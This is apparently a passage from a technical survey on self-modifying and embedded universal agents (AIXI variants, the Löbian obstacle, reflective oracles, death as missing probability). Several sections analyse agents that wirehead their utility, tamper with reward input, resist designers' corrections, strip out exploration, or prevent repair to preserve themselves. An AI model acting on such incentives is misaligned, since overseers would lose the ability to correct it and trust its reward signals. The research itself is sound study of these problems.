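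| Ignorant | $\mathbb{E}\big[u_t(h_k) + \gamma V_t^{\pi}(h_k)\big]$ |
| Realistic | $\mathbb{E}\big[u_t(h_k) + \gamma V_t^{\pi_{k+1}}(h_k)\big]$ |

Here $V^{\pi}(h_k)$ is the value, in the same sense, of the action that policy $\pi$ takes after $h_k$. The hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. The ignorant agent judges all future steps by its current utility function, but assumes that its current policy will keep choosing its actions even if it installs a different one. The realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but expects the newly installed policy to choose its actions. Orseau and Ring's 2011 equation describes a realistic agent.

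For the hedonistic agent, let $u'$ be a function that gives every history a utility of 1. If the agent installs $u'$ at every step, it values its future at $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, which is the highest possible value. Installing $u'$ is therefore optimal, whatever the agent does in the world.

A theorem shows that the ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification. If two outputs have the same world action but different next policies, the environment responds to both in the same way and the agent predicts the same future actions after both, so it values them equally. The agent may therefore install a policy that wrecks it. Everitt and colleagues expect this mistake from designers who assume that an agent's actions can never affect the agent itself.

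The realistic agent is safe in the following sense. If its initial policy $\pi_1$ is optimal, then every policy $\pi_t$ that it later installs acts as well as $\pi_1$ would have, judged by the initial utility function:

$$Q_1(h\,\pi_t(h)) = Q_1(h\,\pi_1(h))$$

where $Q_1$ is the realistic value under $u_1$, and $h$ is the history that has actually occurred. The proof goes step by step. Suppose $\pi_t$ still chooses optimally by this standard, and consider a successor that would choose badly after some possible observation. The agent gives every possible observation a positive probability, so this successor has a lower expected value than $\pi_1$. Therefore $\pi_t$ does not install it, and the successor that it does install also chooses optimally.

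A realistic agent may still rewrite itself, for example into a program that does the same things with less computation, or one that would act badly only in situations that never arise. Everitt and colleagues concede that its good performance is "nearly tautological", since they define its value as the utility it can really expect under its initial utility function. Their result improves on Hibbard's because a realistic agent can break ties in any way without harm. Hibbard's agent had to keep its policy when there was a tie, and with that rule even an ignorant agent would not modify itself.

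### One offer, three answers

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the theorems with an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward for legal moves and wins. A bug in the interface lets the agent type a command that sets its utility function to 1 for every history.

Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, so the highest possible value is 10, and the agent can enter the command along with an ordinary move. If it continues unchanged, it earns an average reward of 0.6 per step, for a total value of $0.6/(1-0.9) = 6$. After the command, it will have no reason to prefer one move to another and will earn only 0.1 per step.

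| Agent | Keep the utility function for good | Enter the command | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | enter it |
| Ignorant | 6 | $0.6 + 0.9 \times 6 = 6$ | either |
| Realistic | 6 | $0.6 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.5$ | keep |

A modified agent is worth 1.5 by the original measure, no matter which kind of agent it was before, but only the realistic agent takes this into account.

The hedonistic agent may become dangerous after it changes its utility function. Restoring the old function would lower the utility it assigns to later steps, so it has a reason to prevent the repair. Everitt and colleagues warn that it might end up caring only about survival. A reward-seeker with a delusion box also ends up this way when its code is under threat. The hedonistic agent might equally not mind being switched off, and Everitt and colleagues do not work out which conditions lead to which result.

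The realistic agent refuses the new utility function, but it may still corrupt the input to its current one, as the reward-seeker does with the delusion box. If it could hack the chess program to report a win after every move, its current utility function would give that outcome a high value. Everitt and colleagues point out that the theorem does not cover this case. Hibbard's proposal is meant to remove this incentive by making utility depend on the agent's model of the game instead of the reported reward. To avoid both problems, an agent would need his kind of utility function as well as the realistic way of valuing the future.

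### Why a realistic agent can still accept the Simpleton Gambit

The reward-seeker of 2011 also judges the future realistically, yet it accepts the Simpleton Gambit and gives up its ability to choose. This does not contradict the theorem, which assumes modification-independence. The gambit violates that assumption because the environment reads the agent's new code and rewards the change.

The chess agent would do the same on the right terms. Suppose its opponent can read its code and promises that, once the agent has entered the command, it will let the agent win at every later step, for a reward of 1 each time. By the agent's current utility function, entering the command is then worth $0.6 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9.6$, against 6 for refusing. The realistic agent accepts only because of the wins. Unlike the hedonistic agent, it gives no weight to how content its successor will be, and it would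 refuse if the opponent's promise were worthless.

*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes a similar case. A machine that wants to maximise paperclip production would normally keep that goal, for the reason Omohundro gave. But a more powerful AI might kidnap it and order it to care about ecosystems instead. If obeying would lead to more paperclips than refusing, obeying is the better choice under the machine's current goal.

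### Changes that the designers want

The realistic agent keeps its goal even when the goal is wrong. Everitt and colleagues list three ways in which this can frustrate its designers:

- If they made a mistake in $u_1$ and try to correct it, the agent will resist.
- If they intend the agent to replace $u_1$ as it learns what people value, it will want to turn itself into an agent that no longer learns. Dewey's weighted sum avoids this, because the learning happens inside a fixed function.
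- If they make the agent explore more than it would choose to, it may remove the part of its program that does so, since extra exploration usually lowers expected utility.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes more broadly that the people who set and enforce an agent's goal become another part of the environment for the agent to shape. It also reports later work by Everitt, Hutter, Kumar and Krakovna, who used causal diagrams to determine when an agent has a reason to tamper with its reward process. One remedy they found is to optimise the current reward function, which is the same as the realistic rule. This removes the agent's incentive to tamper, but the agent still resists correction.

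*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) tries to remove the resistance as well. It takes any goal that places no value on its own preservation and constructs from it a second goal whose holder does not resist interruption. If which goal the agent holds affects only how likely that goal is to last, the same actions are best under both. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024) would instead add higher-level goals, some that keep the other goals nearly fixed and some that let them change at a measured pace. For the first kind, it relies on the Contraction Mapping Theorem, under which repeatedly applying a rule leads to a single fixed point if each application brings any two points closer together by at least a fixed proportion. The theorem does not establish that a real system's revisions of its goals would meet this condition.

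All these results concern changes the agent makes knowingly. Everitt and colleagues mention a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer. The rover has in effect modified itself, but the theorem does not rule this out unless the rover could foresee the damage. The theorem also does not cover changes the environment makes, such as those the survival agent tries to avoid, because the agent does not choose them.

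### When the agent falls slightly short of the best choice

The theorem also assumes that the agent chooses perfectly. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) studied realistic agents with four kinds of small defect. For each kind, they calculated the most that an agent could lose from step $t$ onwards, compared with the best it could do from there. They did not discount this loss for the $t-1$ earlier steps. The last column gives a numerical example with $\gamma = 0.9$ and a highest possible value of 10.

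| Defect | Largest loss from step $t$ | Numerical case |
|---|---|---|
| Choices fall short of the best value by up to $\varepsilon$ | $\min\!\big(\varepsilon/\gamma^{t-1},\ 1/(1-\gamma)\big)$ | $\varepsilon = 0.1$: 0.1 at step 1, 10 from step 45 |
| Utility function is wrong by up to $\varepsilon$ | $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ | $\varepsilon = 0.01$: 0.2 at any step |
| Predicted probabilities are wrong by up to $\varepsilon$ | $\frac{2}{1-\gamma} - \frac{2}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}$ | $\varepsilon = 0.01$: 1.7 at any step |
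| Agent discounts by $\gamma$ when $\gamma_*$ is correct | about $(2\gamma_*^{\,k}-1)/(1-\gamma_*)$ | $\gamma_* = 0.99$: 87 out of 100 at any step |

In the last row, $k = -1/\log_2\gamma$ is the number of steps in which the agent's weights halve. (The shortened formula in the paper has the wrong sign in the exponent.)

Self-modification increases the loss only for the agent that chooses imperfectly. The other three choose perfectly by their own standards, which are slightly wrong. The 2016 theorem implies that they install only successors that do equally well by those standards, so their errors do not build up.

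A constant loss can still be large. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the first seven steps count for more than all later steps together, so the impatient agent prefers full utility for seven steps and none afterwards to no utility for seven steps and full utility afterwards. By the correct weights, the agent loses about 86 of a possible 100 through this choice, and it would make the same mistake if it could not modify itself.

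The imperfect chooser's loss can grow because its early choices give little weight to later steps. A loss of $\delta$ from step $t$ onwards counts as only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ at step 1, so an agent that tolerates a shortfall of $\varepsilon$ at step 1 will tolerate one of $\varepsilon/\gamma^{t-1}$ at step $t$. Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that comes close to this bound. It has two actions, worth 1 and 0, and at each step it switches to the next policy in a series. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the first 44 policies take the action worth 1 and the rest take the action worth 0.

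| Step | Value lost from this step on | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| 30 | 2.06 | 2.12 |
| 40 | 5.90 | 6.09 |
| 45 | 10 | 10 |

Measured from step 1, the whole plan loses the agent 1% of the attainable value. By step 45, the agent has lost everything that was still attainable. A higher discount factor only delays this. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and the same 1% tolerance, the bound reaches its maximum after about 460 steps.

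The bound is an average over what the agent may observe, so a particular run can go wrong much sooner. An agent with the same tolerance might plan to act badly forever if its first observation is one with a probability of 0.01. It would lose 9 if that happened, but its expected loss is only 0.09.

Tětek and colleagues contrast these losses with those of an agent that cannot modify itself, whose loss they say stays within $\varepsilon$. But a fixed program could also act well for 44 steps and badly afterwards, and at step 1 its plan would appear to lose as little as the self-modifying agent's. A fixed agent does better only if its way of choosing is accurate to within $\varepsilon$ at every step. In that case self-modification adds a danger, because the agent may replace an accurate way of choosing with a worse one.

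They describe the result as a worst case and do not expect every such agent to decline this way. Someone who really cares about the future only as much as the agent's weights imply loses at most $\varepsilon$. The decline matters to designers who care about the distant future and introduced discounting only to make planning manageable.

If $\varepsilon = 0$, the bound becomes the theorem of Everitt and colleagues, with a much shorter proof. Tětek and colleagues add that the equality in the theorem holds only with probability 1, and that counterexamples to the original wording are easy to find. However, both papers assume finitely many possible observations, each with a positive probability. Under these assumptions, every finite history has a positive probability, so the original wording is also correct.

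### Learners that rewrite themselves on limited evidence

More recent theorems concern agents that have a limited number of examples instead of a full set of beliefs about the world. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies a learner that can change the kinds of rule it can learn. The learner adopts a change whenever it can prove, given its data, that the change immediately raises its utility.

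In their example, the learner sorts numbers between −1 and 1 into two classes according to the sign of a polynomial. It may raise the polynomial's degree by one whenever this improves its utility. If utility measures how well the polynomial fits 20 training examples, it can keep raising the degree as long as the fit improves. A polynomial of degree 19 can fit any labels on 20 different numbers, even labels chosen by coin toss, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the polynomial will classify new numbers correctly.

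Wang and his co-authors prove that the learner is still guaranteed to learn from enough examples, whatever their source, if and only if the capacity of all the rules it could reach by modifying itself has a fixed limit. Capacity here means the largest number of examples that the rules can label in every possible way. They propose accepting a change only if it improves results on separate data by a set margin and keeps capacity below a cap that depends on the number of training examples.

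Unlike the agents of 2016, this learner considers only its immediate gain. A realistic agent with correct beliefs would expect the poor predictions and refuse the change. The theorem also assumes that all examples come independently from one unchanging source, which is rarely true for an agent whose actions affect what it sees next. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the result to human feedback, which is also a limited set of examples. If the agent's capacity grows without limit, it may fit every correction it receives and still not apply them to new cases.

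A series of sound decisions can also go wrong if each relies on an imperfect measure. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that every update in a series can raise a program's score on a time-limited benchmark while the series as a whole halves the number of tasks the program can solve given enough time. Suppose a program solves ten tasks, but all of them too slowly to score. Each update makes one task fast enough and breaks another. After five updates, the score has risen from 0 to 5, and the number of tasks solved has fallen from 10 to 5. A longer time limit would have revealed the decline.

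*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) reports an experiment in which coding agents could edit written statements of their own values after each round of work. The experiment had six groups of ten runs, including a control group. The gap between the best and worst groups' average final scores was three times as large when the agents could not edit their values. The edited statements became longer and more specific to the task. These edits probably don't contradict the 2016 theorem that a realistic agent has no reason to change what it values. The agents were working on a scored programming task throughout, so the written values probably functioned more as advice on how to do well at it than as a utility function, and even a realistic agent may revise its methods.

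## 2014 to 2026: Agents that must reason about their own program

Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent installs only successors that choose as well as it would. Their proof assumes that the agent knows what each successor will do, which is a strong assumption when the successor is as capable as the agent. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014), Fallenstein and Soares examined this problem for the space-time-embedded agent, whose future programs are part of its environment. AIXI's equation assumes that the agent's later choices will maximise utility, but an embedded agent choosing its next program has to convince itself that they will.

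### The Löbian obstacle

Fallenstein and Soares's agent makes one observation and takes one action, which includes the choice of the program it will run next. An untrusted algorithm, called the suggester, proposes an action with a proof that the action's expected utility is at least that of a default action, called the fallback. The agent takes the proposed action if the proof is valid and the fallback if it is not. As long as its axioms are true, the agent does at least as well as the fallback.

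Suppose such an agent controls the heating in a house. Its fallback is to leave the settings alone, which is worth 0.5. The suggester proposes installing a faster copy of the agent with the same axioms and the same fallback. This looks safe, for the following reason:

1. The copy will either leave the settings alone or do something that it has proved to be worth at least 0.5.
2. Whatever the axioms prove is true.
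3. The copy will therefore achieve at least 0.5.

The agent can establish step 1 by reading the copy's code, but it cannot prove step 2. By Löb's theorem (1955), if a set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic proves "if $\varphi$ is provable, then $\varphi$ is true", it also proves $\varphi$. Suppose $\varphi$ is "flooding the house is worth at least 0.5". To apply step 2 to this claim, the agent must prove that the claim is true if it is provable. The agent can do so only if its axioms already prove the claim.

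Proving from the axioms that flooding is worth 0 does not help, because the agent would still have to rule out that they also prove the opposite, which means proving that they are consistent. Gödel showed that no consistent axioms of this strength can prove their own consistency. The agent could instead examine the suggester closely enough to show that it will never propose flooding, but then it would no longer be relying on the general argument that made the copy look safe.

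The proof of Löb's theorem assumes that the axioms prove "if $\varphi$ is provable, then $\varphi$ is true". It uses a sentence $\psi$ that means "if $\psi$ is provable, then $\varphi$ is true".

1. If $\psi$ is provable, the axioms also prove that it is provable, because checking a proof is a simple computation.
2. Together with $\psi$, this gives a proof of $\varphi$.
3. By the assumption, $\varphi$ is then true.
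4. These steps use only the axioms and show that if $\psi$ is provable, $\varphi$ is true. But that is $\psi$, so the axioms prove $\psi$.
5. Since $\psi$ is provable, $\varphi$ follows.

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had described the difficulty in 2013 as the "Löbian obstacle".

### The button that nobody presses

If a designer added step 2 to the axioms, then by Löb's theorem the enlarged axioms would prove every claim, including false ones. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the danger with an agent whose only goal is that a certain button gets pressed, no matter when. The agent can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice at the next time step with the same code.

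The agent reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed. Since it trusts its next version's proofs, it concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it waits. Every later version reasons the same way, so the button never gets pressed. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

The paradox can arise without formal logic, as long as the agent trusts its successor's reasoning enough. Paul Christiano and others had tried to avoid the Löbian obstacle by replacing proofs with probabilities, but their system had almost the same problem. An agent that uses only the standard axioms of set theory (ZFC) cannot justify waiting, so it takes its fallback action and presses the button. The Löbian obstacle therefore prevents endless postponement as well as safe rewrites, and a remedy has to allow the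 rewrites without allowing the postponement.

### Two partial remedies

One remedy is to give each successor weaker axioms. Let $T_0$ be ZFC, and let each system $T_{n+1}$ consist of $T_n$ plus the assumption that everything $T_n$ proves is true. An agent that uses $T_7$ can justify a successor that uses $T_6$. After seven rewrites the agent uses ZFC and cannot justify another rewrite this way.

The other remedy allows an unlimited number of rewrites but restricts which of its successor's proofs the agent can trust. Fallenstein had constructed an infinite series of true axiom systems, each of which can prove the next sound, but only for claims that a computable property holds at every number. These include "At no time up to $t$ does the AI destroy the world", asserted for every $t$, but not "The button gets pressed at some time", so the agent cannot use its successor's proof of the second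 claim as a reason to wait.

Comparisons of expected utility can have the required form if later steps count for less. Let $v_t$ and $f_t$ be the expected utilities of the suggestion and the fallback at step $t$. The suggestion is at least as good overall exactly when, for every $T$ and $T'$,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma_t v_t + \sum_{t=T+1}^{\infty}\gamma_t \;\ge\; \sum_{t=0}^{T'}\gamma_t f_t$$

The second sum is the most utility that the suggestion could still yield after step $T$. Checking each inequality takes only a finite calculation, provided the utilities, the weights and the total weight are computable rational numbers. This condition excludes agents whose expected utilities are incomputable, such as AIXI.

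The obstacle also affects the Gödel machine, which must prove that a rewrite is strictly better than leaving its software alone. Without a rewrite, it will keep accepting proofs from the same axioms, which it cannot prove are consistent. From inconsistent axioms it might prove anything, including a target theorem for the best possible program. According to Fallenstein and Soares, the machine therefore cannot prove that any rewrite beats continuing as it is. This objection is more basic than Orseau's, which is that the proof search would take too long.

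Their own model represents an environment that overwrites the agent only by a probability that the boundary between agent and environment breaks down, and a utility for that event. The agent cannot work out what a simpleton or a hacker's program would do in its place.

### Why a world with AIXI in it is missing from AIXI's list

AIXI does not reason by proof, but it has a related problem. It considers only environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, and AIXI itself is harder to compute than that, so it does not consider worlds that contain another AIXI. The usual guarantee that a universal agent's predictions converge to the truth does not apply in those worlds, because it requires the prior to give the true environment positive weight, a condition game theorists call a "grain of truth".

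A designer who adds missing policies to an agent's list one at a time may never finish. Suppose agents A and B each have a list of the policies that the other might follow. If A's best policy is not on B's list, the designer can add it. This changes B's beliefs and perhaps B's best policy, which may then be missing from A's list. Adding that policy may change A's best policy again. The designer needs a list that already contains the best policies for agents that use it.

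### Reflective oracles

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, construct such a list using a reflective oracle, a device that Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano introduced in 2015. In the simplest case, programs output 0 or 1. The oracle answers questions of the form "Is the probability that program $M$ outputs 1 on input $x$ greater than $p$?", where $M$ may itself query the oracle. It answers yes if the probability is greater than $p$ and no if it is smaller, and it may answer at random if the two are equal.

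Random answers make the oracle possible, because some questions have no correct definite answer. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. A definite yes would make the probability 0 and a definite no would make it 1, so both would be wrong. If the oracle says yes with probability $y$, the program outputs 1 with probability $1-y$. The answer is consistent only if $1-y = 1/2$, so the oracle must say yes with probability 1/2. If the threshold were 0.7 instead, the oracle would have to say yes with probability 0.3. In Orseau and Ring's theorem, by contrast, randomness is needed because the memory is reset.

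A program can use the oracle to find any probability by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. Ten questions narrow the interval to about a thousandth. The oracle also handles programs that may run forever. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and runs forever with probability 0.2. The oracle assigns output 1 an arbitrary but fixed probability between 0.3 and 0.5, and assigns output 0 the rest.

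Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor used this oracle to build a reflective version of AIXI, which considers all environments that a program with access to the oracle can produce, including those that contain other reflective AIXIs. In 2016 Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so a computer could approximate them. Wyeth and colleagues corrected and extended this work. They describe limit-computable agents that occasionally draw an environment at random from their beliefs and act as if it were the true one. In any computable game with several such players, the probability that a player's policy is within a small margin of the best response to the others tends to 1.

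Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to agents that are part of their world. It can predict its own actions and those of agents as powerful as itself. But its policy maps a complete and true history to an action, and nothing in the environment can replace the policy or edit the history.

### Self-AIXI: predicting one's own choices

In 2023 Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, replaced most of AIXI's search through possible future actions with prediction. Their agent, Self-AIXI, has a mixture $\xi$ of possible environments and a second mixture $\zeta$ of policies that it might itself be following. It updates the second mixture, its self-model, by observing its own actions. After history $h$ it chooses

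$$\pi_S(h) = \arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$$

where $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$ is the expected value of taking action $a$ now and then acting as the self-model predicts.

The lever example, in which the left lever pays 0.5 and the right one pays 1 with probability 0.4, shows how this differs from planning. With two pulls, AIXI starts with the right lever because it will use what it learns. Suppose Self-AIXI expects to make the better choice at the second pull with probability $s$. Starting with the left lever is then worth $0.9 + 0.1s$ and starting with the right $0.6 + 0.5s$. It therefore starts with the right lever only if $s$ is above 0.75, because information is worth less to an agent that doubts it will use it.

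In favourable cases the self-model corrects this. Each choice is at least as good as the self-model's average prediction. As the self-model learns to predict these better choices, the agent evaluates its actions on the basis of a better future, which improves its choices again. Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance converges to AIXI's under two conditions:

- The self-model gives positive weight to the policy that Self-AIXI actually follows.
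- The agent is "sensible off-policy". The self-model may underestimate what the agent could achieve after an action it would not normally take, but not by much more than after the actions it does take.

Later work met the first condition. Wyeth and colleagues and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* used reflective oracles to construct a class of policies that includes Self-AIXI's own. The second condition is harder to meet. With a discount factor of 0.9, the average shortfall after the worst action must exceed the average shortfall after the actions the agent takes by less than about 11%. In the lever example with $s = 0.5$, the self-model underestimates the second pull by 0.05 if the agent starts left, as it does, and by 0.25 if it starts right. Catt and colleagues expected the condition to hold except in exotic cases, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* reports that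 it fails for mixtures based on the universal prior. Self-AIXI might still converge with such a prior, but this proof does not show that it does.

Catt and colleagues also compared practical approximations of the two agents. The self-predicting one did better in three environments and equally well in the other two.

### Joint AIXI: one model for actions and observations

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. Joint AIXI, which Wyeth and Hutter analysed in 2025, applies one universal prior to the whole sequence of actions and observations, so the agent's own actions count as evidence about the world. A hypothesis that made the latest action likely gains weight, and its predictions about the next observation then count for more.

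Joint AIXI's actions are harder to compute than any hypothesis it considers, so it is not guaranteed to learn to predict them. Wyeth and Hutter therefore assumed the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions, and asked whether the agent would still learn to predict its observations. They found that it can fail in a very simple environment, where the reward is 1 after action 1 and 0 after action 0. For some incomputable sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to all the correct rewards so far shrinks to zero. Under Hutter's usual mixture of environments, the same probability never falls below a fixed positive number.

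The universal prior is a semimeasure, so its probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than 1. Wyeth and Hutter get the positive result with a small change, rescaling these probabilities at every step so that they add up to 1. If the model gives 0.45 to one reward and 0.05 to the other, the rescaled values are 0.9 and 0.1. In every deterministic environment, the rescaled probability of the correct next observation tends to 1, whatever actions the agent takes. The original model therefore fails in the simple environment because of the missing probability, not because it is confident in wrong rewards.

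Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the positive result extends to random environments. They also do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the sequence of actions that defeats it. The negative result is therefore a warning about the prior, and how well the agent would behave in ordinary environments remains unknown.

### Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by a group mostly at Google, also uses one model for actions and observations, but it adds hypotheses, called universes, that can contain the agent. A universe $\lambda$ assigns probability $\lambda(a \mid h)$ to the agent's next action and $\lambda(e \mid ha)$ to the observation and reward that follow. The agent's beliefs are a mixture $\rho$ of universes. Its self-model is $\rho(a \mid h)$ and its model of the environment is $\rho(e \mid ha)$. The agent updates the mixture's weights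 using both its actions and its observations.

This matters when the agent meets a copy of itself. Suppose two players each get 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and the other player gets 0. The agent believes with probability $\alpha$ that the other player is an exact copy, and otherwise expects it to cooperate half the time. The agent then expects $0.3 + 0.3\alpha$ from cooperating and $0.6 - 0.4\alpha$ from defecting, so it cooperates if $\alpha$ is above about 0.43. An agent with separate beliefs about itself and its environment would defect in a single round even if it were certain the other player was a copy, because it would treat the other player's choice as unrelated to its own.

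The convergence theorem says that if the mixture gives positive weight to the true universe $\nu$, then with probability 1

$$D_\infty(\rho, \nu \mid h_{<t}) \to 0$$

where $D_\infty$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that $\rho$ and $\nu$ give to any event in the whole future. The agent thus learns to predict the world, the other agents and itself. The condition is harder to meet than for an ordinary environment, because the true universe contains the agent's policy, and the policy depends on the prior. A designer who changes the prior also changes the universe that the agent has to predict.

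Reflective oracles provide a suitable class of universes. The paper also constructs an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, which lets programs query whether $\rho$ gives the next bit $b$ a probability greater than $p$ after history $h$. The mixture $\rho$ is itself an average over programs that may make such queries, so its definition is circular, but the paper proves that at least one consistent solution exists for each suitable prior. Unlike a reflective oracle, the inductor does not assign a program's missing probability to its possible outputs. In return, a program must set a limit on its number of queries for each bit before making the first one. Agents that use the inductor can therefore plan only a finite number of steps ahead, and they must all share one prior.

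The theorem guarantees accurate prediction but not good behaviour. An agent that wrongly believes an untried action would be disastrous may never try it, and can still predict perfectly what will happen as it avoids that action.

### Planning as if the code will survive

A universe can describe an agent that loses its code, since $\lambda(a \mid h)$ can become a simpleton's behaviour after some event. Whether the agent takes this into account depends on how it plans.

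Suppose an agent has two steps left. At the first, it can touch a wire for a reward of 0.7 or leave it alone for 0.5. At the second, action 1 gives a reward of 0.8 and action 0 gives nothing. The agent thinks the wire is equally likely to be harmless or to turn it into a simpleton that takes action 0. Leaving the wire alone has an expected total reward of $0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3$, and touching it has an expected total reward of $0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 1.1$.

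An agent that plans every step itself gets this wrong because it replaces the self-model with the policy it intends to follow. It assumes that it will take action 1 after touching the wire, then updates its beliefs as though it had taken that action, which rules out the universe in which it is a simpleton. It therefore values touching the wire at $0.7 + 0.8 = 1.5$ and touches it. Joint AIXI plans in the same way and would make the same mistake.

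An agent that plans only one step and leaves the rest to its self-model gets the correct value of 1.1. The 2011 equation for an agent whose environment can write to its code works similarly, since it calculates future value from what the returned code would do. Self-AIXI can also get the correct value if its self-model includes policies that turn into a simpleton's after the robot touches the wire. But it updates its self-model only on its own actions, so it learns nothing from watching an identical robot touch the wire and stop working. An agent with a mixture of universes can learn from this, because a universe in which both robots run the same program is simpler than one in which they run different programs.

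The proofs about good choices do not cover such accidents, because they assume that the agent's own rule selects every action. The table shows what each model includes.

| Agent | Predicting its own actions | Having its code overwritten | Having its memory overwritten | Running out of computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallenstein and Soares's proof-checker | a proved minimum for its successor | one probability with a given utility | no | no |
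| Reflective AIXI | yes, through the oracle | no | no | no |
| Self-AIXI | yes, separately from the world | only as a predicted change in its actions | no | no |
| Joint AIXI | yes, together with the world | no, its planning rules it out | no | no |
| Agent with a mixture of universes, planning every step | yes, but planning ignores it | no, its planning rules it out | no | no |
| Agent with a mixture of universes, planning a few steps | yes, together with the world | only as a predicted change in its later actions | no | no |

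None of these agents can end up like the 2012 agent that cannot tell one step from another, because the proof-checker makes only one observation and the others all read a complete and true history. The environment also does not change while they compute. Even the reflective universal inductor limits only the number of questions, and a program may compute for any length of time between them. Wyeth and Hutter regard unlimited computation as the one serious limitation of reflective AIXI, because it makes it unclear how the agent would treat repeated self-improvement.

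## 2016 to 2026: Death as missing probability

AIXI and the agents derived from it keep acting for as long as they receive observations. The universal prior includes programs that eventually stop producing observations, so the probabilities of all possible next observations can add up to less than 1. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proposed interpreting the missing probability as the agent's estimate of the chance that it is about to die.

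### Programs that fall silent

A program stops producing observations if it halts or loops forever without output. If programs that will output nothing more hold 0.2 of the total weight of the programs consistent with the history, the agent assigns a probability of 0.8 to receiving another observation. A designer cannot remove all such programs from the prior, because identifying them would require solving the halting problem.

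For an environment $\nu$, history $h$ and action $a_t$, Martin and his co-authors define the missing probability, or semimeasure loss, as

$$L_\nu(h a_t) = 1 - \sum_{o_t} \nu(o_t \mid h a_t)$$

If no observation arrives, the agent cannot act again, because its policy needs a history that ends with an observation. A semimeasure can represent any pattern of risk. For example, multiplying the probability of each next observation by 0.99 gives the agent a 1% chance of dying at every step.

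### An equivalent world with a death state

One could also model death as a state that the agent can never leave. Martin and colleagues prove that this makes no difference to an agent that maximises reward, provided that the state pays 0. From any environment $\mu$ they construct a second environment $\mu'$:

1. It has one extra observation $d$, for "dead", which carries a reward of 0.
2. Every other observation keeps the probability it has in $\mu$.
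3. The observation $d$ receives the missing probability, $L_\mu(h a_t)$.
4. Once $d$ has occurred, every later observation is also $d$.

The probabilities in $\mu'$ add up to 1. To compare the two environments, take any policy $\pi$ and consider its expected reward at step $k$. Sequences of observations without $d$ have the same probabilities and rewards in both environments. If $d$ has occurred in $\mu'$, the observation at step $k$ is $d$ and adds nothing. Therefore

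$$V^\pi_{\mu'} = \sum_k \gamma_k \Big[\sum_{o_{1:k}\text{ without }d} r_k\, \mu(o_{1:k} \mid a_{1:k}) + 0\Big] = V^\pi_\mu$$

Every policy has the same value in both environments, so the best policy is also the same. The agent treats death as worth 0, although nobody programmed this value into it, and it needs no explicit concept of death.

The proof assumes that the agent counts rewards earned before the environment ends. Hutter's original definition of AIXI with an infinite horizon doesn't count them, as Leike and Hutter show with a choice between two actions. The first gives a reward of 1, and then the environment ends. The second gives a reward of 0.01, and the environment continues forever without further reward. The original AIXI chooses the second, because it counts only rewards in histories that never end.

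### Subtracting 1 from every reward

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0.5 at every step while it lives, and weighs its next 100 steps equally. Living is worth 50 and dying at once is worth 0, so the agent preserves itself. If its designer subtracts 1 from every reward, living is worth −50. Dying at once is still worth 0, because a dead agent receives no rewards to subtract from, so the agent now seeks death.

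This is surprising because adding a constant to every reward normally leaves an agent's choices unchanged. If the constant is $c$, the value of policy $\pi$ changes by

$$c \sum_k \gamma_k\, P^\pi(\text{the agent receives observation } k)$$

If the agent cannot die, each of these probabilities is 1 and the change is the same for every policy, but for a mortal agent the change depends on how long the agent expects to live. A positive $c$ in effect rewards the agent for each step it lives, and a negative $c$ penalises it. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant has no such effect, because it leaves a reward of zero unchanged.

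A shift can change the agent's attitude to risk well before it makes death attractive. For example, the risky and cautious programs from the discussion of embedded agents earn 0.9 and 0.5 per step. Over 1,000 steps, they can expect to live for about 100 and 632 steps respectively.

| Added to every reward | Die at once | Cautious program | Risky program | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 316 | 90 | cautious |
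| −0.45 | 0 | 32 | 45 | risky |
| −1 | 0 | −316 | −10 | die at once |

If neither program could be destroyed, they would earn 500 and 900 before the shift, and the difference would still be 400 after any shift.

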